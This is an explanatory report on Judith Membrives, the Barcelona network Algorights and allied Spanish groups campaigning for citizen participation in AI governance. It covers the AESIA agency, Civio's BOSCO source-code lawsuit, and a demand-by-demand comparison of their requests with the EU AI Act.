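# Judith Membrives, Algorights and the campaign for citizen participation in AI governance in Spain

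## Who Judith Membrives is and what Algorights does

Algorights is a Barcelona-based network that promotes human rights and civil-society participation in artificial intelligence (AI). Civil society here means organisations independent of government and business, such as rights groups, consumer federations and charities. Judith Membrives i Llorens, who trained in design and philosophy, has spoken publicly as a member of the network. She has also worked on digitalisation at Lafede.cat, a Catalan federation of organisations for global justice. Membrives, Algorights and their allies want people affected by automated systems to have a say in how governments regulate and use those systems.

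Much of the campaign concerns the AI Act and AESIA, Spain's state agency for the supervision of artificial intelligence. The AI Act is a European Union regulation, adopted in 2024, that imposes stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks to people. ACCIÓ (2025), the Catalan government's business agency, has told companies that a provider claiming an exception from the high-risk rules must hand over its written assessment if AESIA asks for it.

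### The network

Outside descriptions of Algorights are about a sentence long. The *Digital rights* directory of the Civic Tech Field Guide, an international catalogue of civic technology, lists it under Barcelona as a collaborative network for the protection of human rights and the participation of civil society in AI. Canòdrom's *Changes at "How does the AI Act affect us?"*, the revision log of a 2024 event notice, contains a close variant of this description. Canòdrom is a Barcelona centre for digital and democratic innovation and the venue for most of the events below. Neither description gives a founder, founding date, legal form or source of funding. Public sources identify Membrives as a member of Algorights, but none identifies her as its founder.

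According to the same revision log, Canòdrom first announced Membrives and Anabel Arias as speakers and members of Algorights. It then changed Arias's affiliation to CECU, a Spanish federation of consumers and users, but still listed Membrives under Algorights. Membrives also had a post at Lafede.cat, so both speakers had roles in larger organisations. Algorights may therefore be a network through which people from established groups work together on AI, with few or no staff of its own, but two people are weak evidence for this.

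Algorights was active by the end of May 2022, when it held a conference at Canòdrom called Democracy, Algorithms and Resistances with Lafede.cat and the anti-racist project AlgoRace. The organisers' theme was an AI "more democratic, decolonial and respectful of human rights", according to *Towards open and inclusive artificial intelligence* by Punt TIC, a Catalan network of public centres for digital access and training. Algorights was still organising public events two years later, but it is unclear whether it has done so since. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists it beside campaigns from late 2025 and early 2026, though a directory may still list projects that have ended.

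### From interface design to digital policy

According to *AI, Rights and Democracy*, Canòdrom's speakers' page for a 2023 series of talks, Membrives completed three years of a philosophy degree, then graduated in communication with a specialisation in user-experience research and multimedia design. She later took a master's in contemporary philosophy with a focus on technoscience. In 2023 she was teaching design and the philosophy of technology at university and preparing a doctorate on AI. Canòdrom also mentions experience in technology consulting, more than four years of independent research on power, technology and the stories people tell about it, and close ties to grassroots hacktivist groups and associations in her town.

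World IA Day's undated volunteer profile, *Judith Membrives i Llorens*, shows more of her commercial work. "IA" here stands for information architecture, the organising and labelling of content so that people can find it, although *inteligencia artificial* has the same initials. The profile describes a user-experience adviser at the UXLab of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, who also lectured at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, an online university. She was then guiding start-ups on technology and service design, under the motto "Ask all the questions". The full name matches the one in Lafede.cat's publications, and the field and university teaching match Canòdrom's biography, so this is almost certainly the same woman.

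User-experience research means finding out how people use a product and changing the product accordingly. There may be a direct link between that work and a campaign for public participation. But in the public-sector systems that Lafede.cat worries about, the user is often an official who reads a score on a screen, and the person whom the score describes may never see the interface.

Membrives began working on such systems professionally at Lafede.cat, a federation of more than 120 Catalan organisations working on development cooperation, human rights and peace. Her job there concerned the effects of digitalisation. On 30 March 2023 she gave an online talk for Punt TIC's centres on AI, human rights and the future of education. She presented the work of Lafede.cat's Digitisation and Human Rights Group and discussed public policy cases involving AI. According to Punt TIC, she warned that databases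 carry existing inequalities into the systems built on them.

The most substantial work from this post that bears her name is *Algoritmes i intel·ligència artificial al sector públic* (Jiménez Arandia, 2024), a guide for public administrations that she coordinated and gave its final review. The journalist Jiménez Arandia wrote it, drawing on contributions from the communication scholar Sara Suárez-Gonzalo, the computer scientist Javier Sánchez Monedero and Paula Boet, an adviser at Barcelona City Council. Its arguments are therefore primarily those of Jiménez Arandia and the contributors, and Membrives's only in that she steered the project.

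The guide shows what concerns the whole circle. It covers automated decision systems, which Jiménez Arandia defines as any processes that use large amounts of data, algorithms and sometimes machine learning to improve a public service or decision. Most support an official, who formally still makes the decision. He grants that some are harmless, such as software that sorts applications to a language school by family income and gives the same result as a clerk would, only faster. RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used for more than a decade, raises more serious concerns. It assigns each prisoner a risk level based on dozens of factors, including criminal record and family and social ties outside prison. The result goes to prison staff and to judges who decide on matters such as moving a prisoner to a more open regime. Sánchez Monedero objects that a statistical model of this kind captures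 how a population behaves but loses the assessment of the individual.

From there the guide moves to advice:

- bring affected communities into the design and monitoring of a system;
- assess its impact before putting it into use, and repeat the assessment afterwards;
- give audits to independent third parties, and not to the developer or a consultancy with interests of its own;
- publish registers of the algorithms in use;
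- write safeguards into procurement contracts;
- repair the harm when a system has wronged people, including through meetings between them and the officials responsible.

Jiménez Arandia is especially critical of outsourcing. He complains that administrations buy systems from private firms and then pay other private firms to check them, and he saw the government designing even AESIA this way.

### Explaining AI to the public

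Membrives has appeared at Canòdrom in two capacities. In 2023 she spoke there for Lafede.cat, in a series called "AI, Rights and Democracy" that ran from February to November. The series consisted of four evening discussions, on the basics of AI, on public policy and discrimination, on journalism and on the platform economy, followed by a workshop in which Estampa, a collective of artists and programmers, showed how AI models work.

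Her session, on 18 May, was about journalism. The other speakers were Patricia Ventura, a researcher on the ethics of AI in communication, and two journalists, Carles Planas Bou of *El Periódico* and Enric Borràs of the newspaper *Ara*. Borràs described software already used in Catalan newsrooms to track audiences in real time and schedule posts for the hours when most people will read them. Planas Bou said that *El Periódico* did not yet use generative AI widely. According to Canòdrom's *La intel·ligència artificial s'apodera del periodisme*, Membrives said that social and human rights organisations struggle to get their stories into the press because technology reporters pass them on to the economics, politics or society desk, and no desk treats the subject as a whole. She added that the experts journalists quote are the people responsible for a technology, never those who suffer its consequences.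 She also wanted schools to teach pupils to think critically about technology as well as to program.

Paul Zalduendo and Bru Aguiló studied AI coverage in seven media outlets during the first half of 2022, for Lafede.cat and the media observatory Mèdia.cat. More than 70% of the news items took what they called a techno-solutionist view, presenting only the supposed benefits of the technology. Business sources had the leading role, according to the summary in Canòdrom's *Media Media (AI, Rights and Democracy)*, which also links to a recording of the panel. These findings support the complaint about whose voices reach print. They have less bearing on how newsrooms treat the groups that approach them, and the evidence for that is Membrives's own experience. The sources are closely connected, since Lafede.cat, which employs Membrives, had promoted the study, and Aguiló also coordinated the Canòdrom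 series.

Membrives returned a year later, this time for Algorights. According to Canòdrom's original notice, "How does the AI Act affect us?" took place on the morning of 31 May 2024 and lasted an hour and a half. Canòdrom, Algorights and the Decidim Association organised it together. Decidim is a digital platform for citizen participation, which public bodies can use to consult residents, so its association was a natural partner for a session on whether citizens understand the AI Act. Membrives and Arias were to introduce the legal framework and then open a debate with specialists in technology and policy from across Spain.

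The organisers asked how the act protects people, whether it affects everyone equally, and whether anyone can really feel safe under it. The second question is the most pointed. A law that sorts systems by risk formally treats every citizen alike, but a person who applies for benefits or crosses a border on foot will encounter far more high-risk systems than someone who does neither. The EU was completing the law that spring, so the audience could no longer do much about its wording, but how Spain would apply it was still open.

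Membrives also had a minor part in a much larger publication, *Los engranajes de la máquina* ("The gears of the machine"), a collection on AI and inequality that the development charity Oxfam Intermón put together for Barcelona City Council, which published it in December 2024. The collection (Abrougui, Chander et al., 2024) covers subjects from the environmental cost of data centres and the working conditions of delivery riders to military AI in Gaza and chatbots in the 2024 European elections. Oxfam Intermón chose the subjects by adapting a framework for measuring inequality based on the economist Amartya Sen's work. The charity added two global areas, geopolitical influence and ecological impact, to the framework's seven areas of life, which include health, education, decent work and political voice.

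Membrives was one of eleven reviewers. This suggests that she is respected in the field but little more, since the publishers state that the conclusions belong to each author alone. Two people named in the Lafede.cat guide also contributed. Suárez-Gonzalo wrote the introduction, where she responds to the common remark that AI has come to stay by arguing that somebody brought it. Jiménez Arandia wrote the chapter on automated welfare benefits.

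### The partners and IA Ciudadana

Among the groups around Algorights, Lafede.cat has the members, a working group on digitalisation and the capacity to publish, while AlgoRace contributes an analysis of racism. In 2022 AlgoRace had a team of six, three from racialised groups and three white, with expertise in AI, anti-racism, anti-colonialism and communication. It examines how Spanish institutions and companies use algorithms, discusses the consequences with the communities concerned and aims to turn the results into recommendations for public institutions. It has also written an introduction to algorithmic discrimination for social movements, which Jiménez Arandia used for the Lafede.cat guide. AlgoRace was still active in October 2025, when Punt TIC announced a Canòdrom event on migration, memory and algorithms with an AlgoRace member.

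Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, carried out an external audit of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to estimate the danger to women who have reported gender-based violence and decide what protection to give them. The Lafede.cat guide lists this audit among its sources. Research on VioGén, as summarized by Jiménez Arandia, has found that women often file reports without legal or psychological support, and that officers with little training in gender-based violence record the answers fed into the algorithm. These problems arise well before the system calculates anything, and an outside audit can reveal them in a way that a general statement of principle cannot.

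The Observatory of Work, Algorithm and Society covers employment. One of its members, the economist Sergi Cutillas, spoke in the Canòdrom series on platform work, alongside a labour lawyer and a trade unionist. The observatory's visible ties, like those of Eticas, are to the events and publications of Algorights's partners. Only Lafede.cat, AlgoRace, Canòdrom and the Decidim Association clearly organised something with Algorights itself.

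Alongside these contacts is a more formal alliance, IA Ciudadana ("Citizen AI"), a coalition that had 16 social organisations in October 2023, with others attached as observers. It says its goal is to widen society's participation in regulating AI and in deciding how institutions use algorithms, and it calls its approach participatory democracy. This goal clearly resembles Algorights's two aims. There is also a personal link, since CECU, the federation Arias spoke for, carries the coalition's statement on its website.

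IA Ciudadana may have grown out of the Barcelona network, but a shared aim and one shared name do not establish this, and it remains unconfirmed whether Algorights is among the 16. The coalition had a national platform at a good time, because Spain held the presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2023. This gave the Spanish government a central part in negotiating the AI Act, and IA Ciudadana addressed its demands to the negotiators.

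## The case for giving the public a say in AI governance

### Membrives's argument and its missing step

The clearest record of Membrives's own reasoning is her hour-long Punt TIC talk of March 2023, though only an outline is available because Punt TIC reported it in a handful of quotations. Human beings create AI, she said, so power relations run through it. She added that technology can enlarge the inequalities it picks up from databases, not just perpetuate them. She concluded that people must control and supervise the most vulnerable points of AI "through human interventions".

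These arguments don't yet establish a role for the public. Human intervention could come from an official who reviews each score or an auditor the ministry hires. Someone could accept everything Membrives said about bias and conclude that Spain needs better statisticians. Concluding that the public should take part because technology is not objective requires another premise, and there are two plausible candidates.

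One possible argument is that people affected by a system notice failures that its designers and operators miss. Membrives came close to this argument at Canòdrom when she complained about whom journalists quote, but she was talking about the press. The other possible argument is that people have a right to share in decisions that affect them, whether or not their involvement improves the decisions. The legal scholar Montero Caro (2024), in *The human right to participate and its connection to artificial intelligence*, bases this right on Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which everyone may take part in government.

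If the case for participation rests on knowledge, participation is justified by the errors it finds, and a good audit might find them instead. No audit can replace participation if the case rests on rights. But Article 21 allows people to take part through freely chosen representatives, which Spaniards already do by electing a parliament.

### The 2022 letter on AESIA

In September 2022 Algorights and six other groups drafted an open letter to the government about AESIA, which was then only a plan. The others were Lafede.cat; AlgoRace; Eticas; the Observatory of Work, Algorithm and Society; Komons; and Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions through journalism and legal action. Membrives has ties to two of the seven groups, but her name is not on the letter.

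Statewatch, a civil liberties group that signed, put the total at 60 organisations in its notice *Spain*. The published list is slightly shorter and includes one association twice. The signatories include the network European Digital Rights, the consumer federation CECU, and groups representing Spanish archivists, Catalan parents' associations, domestic workers and Barcelona taxi drivers.

The signatories wanted the government to involve civil society organisations in designing AESIA and setting its aims. According to the English text, Fair Trials' *Civil society organizations claim our role to the Spanish Agency*, they also wanted the agency to supervise public and private bodies that develop or use algorithms, and to hold them accountable for discriminatory effects. They wanted AESIA to be independent and to explain algorithms to the public through tools that are easy to find and understand.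 They also demanded a clear strategy for civil society participation in AI policy, with formal channels to the government.

The Spanish text, Fair Trials' *Organizaciones de la sociedad civil reclamamos nuestra participación en la Agencia Estatal* (2022), differs from the English version on two points. It calls for an agency that is independent in its structure, composition and remit, while the English version calls for an independent body whose structure, composition and remit are transparent. The Spanish demand is stronger because independence in composition limits who may sit on the board. The Spanish text also presents the formal channels as a way to promote public debate, which the English version requests separately.

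Participation can mean at least four things in this setting, and they give people very different amounts of power:

- The government consults organisations and remains free to ignore them. The signatories plainly requested this, and they wanted it to be permanent and not to depend on an invitation.
- Civil society holds seats in official bodies. The signatories did not ask for a place on AESIA's board, though a role in setting the agency's aims could have led to one.
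- Affected groups help to assess a particular system, as when benefit claimants test software before an office adopts it. The letter contains no such request, although Jiménez Arandia's guide for Lafede.cat later recommended the practice.
- Citizens deliberate directly, for example in an assembly chosen by lot. The signatories called for public debate but proposed no procedure for it.

In practice, "the public" in this letter means organisations. Its main argument is also the one from knowledge, that the government should draw on the experience of groups that already work on these problems. Other Spanish organisations have gone further. Portal de la Transparencia's *Propuestas sociedad civil al V Plan de Gobierno Abierto*, the official index of proposals for Spain's fifth open government plan, includes several from a group called Political Watch. The group wanted citizens' assemblies to feed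 into the decisions of both Congress and the central administration. It also wanted official advisory bodies to have members more representative of society and a chair from civil society.

### Objections and replies

Montero Caro supplies the rights premise, but she also gives the best reason to doubt the conclusion drawn from it. She prefers representative to direct democracy, partly because direct democracy is impractical in a large country and partly because representatives have to justify their positions in public, which she thinks pushes them towards the general interest and away from particular ones. In her view, other forms of participation may complement elections but never replace them. Her reasoning favours a minister who answers to parliament over an association that answers to its members, though she was not writing about AESIA and she counts work in civil society organisations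 among the practices that strengthen democratic institutions.

The Spanish State's lawyer made a related argument in Civio's lawsuit over BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for cheaper electricity. The lawyer argued that the software is only a tool within an administrative procedure, which still ends in a decision fully subject to the law. Someone who gets a wrong result can therefore challenge it like any other official decision, and if that safeguard is enough, outside groups have little to add.

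Both arguments assume that somebody can see what the software does. Parliament votes on the law that sets out who receives a benefit, but not on the code that applies it. A claimant who is refused sees only that result, not the rule that produced it, which may have produced thousands of others. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), an article in the Spanish law journal *Eunomía*, argues that an algorithm that determines official decisions in advance functions as a regulation and so should meet the same standards of transparency. The article's argument covers only transparency, but Spanish ministries also hold public consultations on draft regulations. If the comparison is sound, it is hard to see why they should not consult the public on the code as well.

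Another objection is that organised groups do not represent citizens as a whole. Nobody elected the signatories of the 2022 letter, and some have interests of their own, such as taxi drivers, who compete with ride-hailing apps. The signatories can reply that they asked to be heard, not to decide, and that they include associations of workers whom automated systems may rank or manage. This is a good answer if the government is only consulting them, but it would not justify giving them voting seats. That would require a public rule for choosing who fills the seats, and the letter contains none. An assembly chosen by lot would meet the objection better, but its members would start without the expertise the signatories offered.

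Some of the sharpest doubts about consultation come from people who want more participation. The Plataforma del Tercer Sector, an alliance of Spanish social organisations, already takes part in the government's Open Government Forum. In its proposals for the same plan, it reported a general criticism that the forum's working groups spend too much time accounting for past work and too little on new ideas, and it asked the government to make them "real" instruments of participation. One citizen complained that the draft commitments were vague and did not say whether the public's proposals would bind anybody. Neither accused the government of using consultation as cover, but their complaints show how officials could do so by holding meetings, recording who attended and changing nothing. The letter has no safeguard against this, because a formal channel guarantees a hearing but does not oblige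 the government to act on what it hears.

### Civio's lawsuit over BOSCO

Civio's case over BOSCO tests whether outside scrutiny finds anything that officials and courts would miss. Neither Algorights nor Membrives was a party to it. BOSCO is the program that electricity suppliers use to check whether a customer counts as a vulnerable consumer and so qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. Civio asked the responsible ministry for technical documents and for the source code, the instructions that determine what the program does.

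In February 2019 Spain's transparency council upheld part of Civio's complaint. The ministry had to hand over the technical specification and test results but could withhold the code. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the foundation revealed the same year that significant errors in BOSCO prevented eligible people from receiving the discount. Civio sued for the code but lost in December 2021, and it lost its appeal in April 2024.

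The lower courts had two main reasons, according to the Spanish Supreme Court's later review, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). One was intellectual property, which Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) dismissed as an excuse. The other was security, which deserves to be taken more seriously. A senior ministry technician warned that attackers could search the code for an unknown flaw and use it to reach connected databases. Those databases held tax and social security records, and in some cases showed that an applicant had a disability or had suffered gender-based violence.

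Civio asked the Supreme Court for access to the whole code or, failing that, the lines that determine the decision, so that it could compare them with the law. The court ruled in Civio's favour on 11 September 2025. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration, not just a principle to guide officials. In *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, Wisner Glusko (2025) reads the ruling as requiring the State to give Civio access to the code.

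The errors are the best evidence in this debate for the premise about knowledge. People who lost the discount could always challenge their own refusals, but an outside organisation, Civio, revealed a fault in the program itself. The finding is Civio's own, and Civio was trying to win a case. Even so, it makes the State's assurance that ordinary legal review is enough look much weaker.

The case is less encouraging as a model for public participation. Almost seven years passed between Civio's complaint to the transparency council and the final ruling, and few associations could sustain a lawsuit for that long. Civio also won only the right to inspect a program that the ministry had already designed and put into use. BOSCO is fairly easy to inspect because it checks applicants against legal requirements. The code of a system that learns from data reveals much less, so an outsider would also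 need to know about the data and the training.

### AESIA, the observatory and the register

The government set AESIA's structure on 22 August 2023, eleven months after the letter. BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), published in Spain's official gazette, attaches the agency to what was then the ministry of economic affairs and digital transformation, through its secretariat of state for digitalisation and AI. Ministers used an urgent procedure to have the agency ready for the AI Act. The preamble mentions a report from the legal service and other compulsory reports, but no consultation with civil society organisations.

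AESIA's Governing Council has nine members: the president, the director, four officials from the digital ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and an AI expert who represents "the ecosystem" (esmartcity.es, 2023). Two official advisory bodies jointly propose the expert. The council still included the six ministry representatives and the expert when it met in February 2025, as AESIA opened its offices in A Coruña (esmartcity.es, 2025). The statute also provides for a control committee, two subdirectorates and a general secretariat, but not for an advisory council drawn from civil society.

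This composition is much less independent than the Spanish letter demanded. Ministry officials hold six of the nine seats, though the signatories wanted the body to supervise public administrations as well as companies. The expert could come from a rights group, but "the ecosystem" could equally mean the AI industry, and one vote in nine would have little effect.

The government made a more specific promise about OBISAL, a planned observatory of the social impact of algorithms. According to a civil society submission for the open government plan, the secretariat of state met IA Ciudadana in September 2022 and May 2023 and undertook to develop the observatory, which would answer to AESIA. It also promised civil society a direct and formal part in OBISAL. This would have been more than the letter explicitly requested, but the role would have been in an observatory rather than in AESIA, the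 agency with the powers.

The submission does not name its author. It refers to "our position" in the litigation over source code, which points to Civio, but Civio filed a separate set of 19 proposals under its own name. The author is therefore more likely to be a coalition that includes Civio, and IA Ciudadana is the obvious candidate because the submission describes its meetings. Neither the authorship nor the account of what officials promised has been confirmed.

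It also called for a public register of the automated systems that Spanish administrations use, on the grounds that nobody can monitor a system without knowing it exists. The register would cover simple rule-based programs as well as risk prediction and generative AI. Each entry would explain how the system works and include the test cases officials used to check it. Outsiders could obtain the source code or, for systems that learn, information about the training process and data.

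The authors had requested information on more than a dozen systems. They said officials had refused on grounds ranging from intellectual property to national security, or because a system was merely internal. Departments also differed in what they disclosed. The secretariat of state for AI had published the code of Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, while some ministries refused all access to theirs. The Supreme Court's ruling should make such refusals harder to defend, but people still have to find out which systems to ask about.

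The government collected 424 proposals for its open government plan in March 2024 and approved the final version in October 2025. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *V Plan de Gobierno Abierto de España 2025-2029* (2025) contains 218 initiatives, under headings that include citizens' conventions, participation in advisory bodies and a code of good practice for AI in the administration. Some of this resembles what Political Watch wanted. No heading mentions OBISAL or a register of algorithms, though an individual initiative might cover one of them.

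España Digital's *Observatory on the Social and Ethical Impact of Algorithms*, a page on the government's digital strategy website, lists OBISAL as a line of action but gives only the title. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that the observatory has opened or that civil society organisations have a guaranteed role in AESIA. Xnet, a Barcelona digital rights collective that signed the 2022 letter, described Spain's general pattern as "announcements without implementation" in its chapter of the rule of law report by Liberties (2026), a European federation of civil liberties groups. Xnet was writing about judges, lobbying and corruption, but the description fits OBISAL so far, though the open government plan runs until October 2029.

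## What Algorights and its allies asked of the EU AI Act, and what they got

While pressing the Spanish government over AESIA, Algorights and its partners also tried to change the AI Act. They had a draft law, so they could ask for changes to particular articles, and anyone can now compare those requests with the adopted text.

### The act's risk categories

The act has four levels of risk, according to WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024). Article 5 prohibits systems that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems are legal but must meet extensive requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, carry only transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems carry none.

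The act's high-risk category covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, and the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, access to public benefits, policing and migration control. The act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Most of the Spanish demands concerned Annex III and deployers, because a job applicant or benefits claimant deals with the employer or benefits office and rarely with the software company.

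### From the 2021 statement to the 2023 declaration

The European Commission proposed the act in 2021. Later that year Algorights and Lafede.cat signed a joint statement asking for a law that put fundamental rights first. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* names 115 signatories, eleven of them listed under Spain, but the Spanish groups later put the total at 123. Ten organisations wrote the statement, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, and none was Spanish. The signature is the earliest known trace of Algorights, which held its conference at Canòdrom the following year.

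On 17 May 2023 Algorights, which had previously only signed open letters, helped draft one to the Spanish government. It promoted the letter with Lafede.cat, AlgoRace, Eticas, Civio, CECU, the Observatory of Work, Algorithm and Society and the Institut de Drets Humans de Catalunya. Spain was about to take over the presidency of the EU Council and would represent the member states in the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a law's final wording. Statewatch's *Open Letter to the Spanish Presidency of the Council* (2023) lists 61 signatories, including Amnistía Internacional and Oxfam Intermón, but does not name Membrives.

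The promoters based their letter on the 2021 statement but left out its demands on accessibility and the environmental impact of AI. They added that deployers should involve civil society and affected people when assessing a system's impact on rights. This point does not appear in AlgorithmWatch's summary of the 2021 statement. They also raised concerns about a proposal, made during the negotiations, that would give companies a way to avoid the high-risk category.

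IA Ciudadana's declaration of 5 October 2023 was shorter and put participation first. It argued that everyone has a right to take part in public affairs that affect their lives, and that participation leads to fairer decisions (IA Ciudadana, 2023). The coalition repeated the demands on bans, classification and impact assessments but dropped those on standards and redress. Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December, according to European Sources Online, and the act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

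### The five demands and the adopted law

The letter had five headings, most containing several requests. The table compares the main requests with the law as of December 2026.

| Demand in May 2023 | Adopted law | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** Ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, live or afterwards, by anyone | Article 5 bans live use by police, with exceptions | Partly met |
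| Ban crime prediction by public authorities | Article 5 bans predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits | Partly met |
| Ban risk profiling and AI polygraphs in migration control | Annex III treats them as high-risk | Not met |
| Ban emotion recognition | Article 5 bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
| Ban biometric categorisation by protected characteristics | Article 5 bans inferring some of them, such as race, religion and sexual orientation | Partly met |
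| Ban manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people | Article 5 bans both, but only above a threshold of significant harm | Partly met |
| **2.** Treat every Annex III system as high-risk | Article 6 lets providers claim exceptions | Not met |
| **3.** Make all deployers register high-risk systems | Article 49 covers public authorities only | Partly met |
| Make public authorities register all their AI | Article 49 covers high-risk systems only | Not met |
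| Make all deployers of high-risk systems assess the impact on rights and publish the result | Article 27 covers some deployers, with limited publication | Partly met |
| Involve civil society and affected people in the assessment | Article 27 contains no such duty | Not met |
| **4.** Explain AI-assisted decisions and let people object to them | Article 86 gives a limited right to an explanation | Partly met |
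| Let individuals and organisations complain to an authority | Article 85 lets anyone do so | Met |
| Create a right to go to court and to have an organisation act for you | The act leaves this to existing law | Not met |
| Provide collective redress | Article 110 extends an EU directive on consumer group actions to the act | Partly met |
| **5.** Keep technical standards out of fundamental rights | Article 40 gives standards legal weight here too | Not met |
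| Fund and support civil society's part in writing standards | Article 40 calls for balanced representation but provides no money | Partly met |

The signatories argued that the bans were needed to prevent mass surveillance and deeper inequality. Live biometric identification usually means matching faces on camera against a database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets police use it only to find victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Police normally need advance permission from a judge or an independent authority. In the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) of the version from the Council of the European Union (2024), the legislators justify these exceptions by saying that the public interest outweighs the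 risk. That is hard to dispute when a child has been kidnapped. But police can use an exception only if the cameras and software are already in place, and a later parliament can add more exceptions. The absolute ban the signatories wanted would have removed the reason to build the system.

The act's rule on crime prediction leaves a wide gap. Annex III, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, classes tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, rather than banning them, if they do not rely solely on profiling. RisCanvi, the Catalan prisons' risk tool, also uses a prisoner's criminal record, so the act probably permits it, if it counts as AI at all. The letter's wording would probably have banned it. The act's bans took effect in February 2025, but about a year later Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

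The signatories wanted every system in Annex III to count as high-risk "without further ado", as the Commission had originally proposed before later changes added exceptions. They warned that these would give providers too much discretion, create legal uncertainty and lead countries to apply the act differently. IA Ciudadana accused big technology companies of introducing the exceptions, which it compared to letting the wolf decide whether to guard the hens. The legislators replied in the recitals that some systems used in sensitive fields have no real influence on decisions and pose no significant risk.

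The European Commission's *Article 6*, part of its online edition of the act, lists the exceptions. A provider may claim one if its system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system and show it to the authorities on request, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The signatories opposed this self-assessment, though many of the systems they feared profile people and so can't be exempted.

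The third demand concerned what deployers must tell the public. The signatories argued that researchers, organisations and affected people cannot hold anyone to account without knowing where a system is in use. Article 49 of the Act requires public authorities, but not private deployers, to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. BOSCO, the program in Civio's lawsuit, might not have had to be registered even under the letter's proposal, because under the Act's recitals, software that only carries out rules written by people does not count as AI.

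A fundamental rights impact assessment is a study, done before a system is used, of how it may affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will supervise the system and how people can complain. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must send the results to the national supervisory authority. Only public authorities have to put a summary in the database, and the Commission's text omits this requirement for policing and migration.

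The best argument for these limits is that they are proportionate. A small shop that rents a scheduling tool knows little about its design, and requiring the shop to study the tool's effects might produce only paperwork. This does not explain why a ministry need not consult anyone. Participation mattered most to Algorights, and the legislators accepted the idea but did not require it. *Recital 96*, which accompanies the duty, suggests that deployers could involve affected groups and civil society organisations where appropriate, but a recital creates no obligation.

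The signatories also wanted people to be able to understand and challenge decisions. Their letter asked for a right to an explanation that covered every system within the act's scope, with explanations suitable for children and people with disabilities. Article 86 of the act covers only high-risk systems. It lets people ask a deployer what part the system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or rights. Under Article 85, any person or organisation may complain to an authority, but the authority need only take the complaint into account.

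On the remaining demands, the European Commission's *Recital 170* gives the legislators' answer that national and EU law already provide effective remedies. The Spanish State's lawyer made much the same argument about BOSCO. Existing remedies may be enough for a person who knows that an algorithm was involved and can afford a lawyer, but the signatories wanted organisations to be able to act for everyone else.

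Their last and most technical demand concerns harmonised standards, the detailed specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a provider who follows these standards complies with the act, as Nathalie Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The signatories objected that industry dominates the committees and that a technical standard should not decide whether a system is free of bias. The act's recitals justify standards as a way to give providers workable technical solutions. That is reasonable for record-keeping or cybersecurity, but the presumption also covers the rules on managing risks to fundamental rights and checking data for bias, which involve judgements about how much unfairness to accept.

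### Two recruitment tools

Suppose a company sells two tools to employers. The first reads job applications, predicts how well each applicant will perform and ranks them. The second puts every CV into the same layout without scoring or removing anything. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that Annex III covers AI for recruitment and selection, including software that filters applications and evaluates candidates.

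The ranking tool is high-risk under both rules, under the letter's because it is in Annex III and under Article 6 because it profiles people. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, lists an automated job matching and ranking tool as high-risk. Leaving the final choice to a recruiter would not alone change the classification, according to *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines.

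The two rules differ on the layout tool. If the tool falls within Annex III, the letter's rule makes it high-risk, and the company must set up risk management, human oversight and the other high-risk safeguards for something close to a word-processing function. Under Article 6, the company could claim that the tool only performs a narrow procedural task. The recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task, which fits the tool well. The company would record its reasoning and register the tool, but would avoid the high-risk duties.

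Article 6 gives the more sensible result for this tool, provided that the company has described it correctly. But if the software fails to recognise foreign diplomas and leaves those fields blank, a recruiter may reject good candidates without knowing why. And if an update adds a score for gaps in employment, the tool has begun to profile people. The letter's rule would impose checks before either fault did damage. It would still leave some discretion, because the company could argue that a formatting tool isn't a recruitment system and so isn't in Annex III. A better rule might keep the exceptions and make providers publish their reasoning, so that outsiders could challenge it.

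Even for the ranking tool, the letter's demands would have given a rejected applicant more protection than the Act does. The signatories wanted employers to register their use of the tool and assess its effect on rights, but the Act requires neither of an ordinary private employer. The applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86, but first has to find out that the tool was used to rank applicants.

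### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the EU's digital laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to delay the rules for uses including software that analyses CVs. The part on AI became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, including the classification rules and rights impact assessments, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

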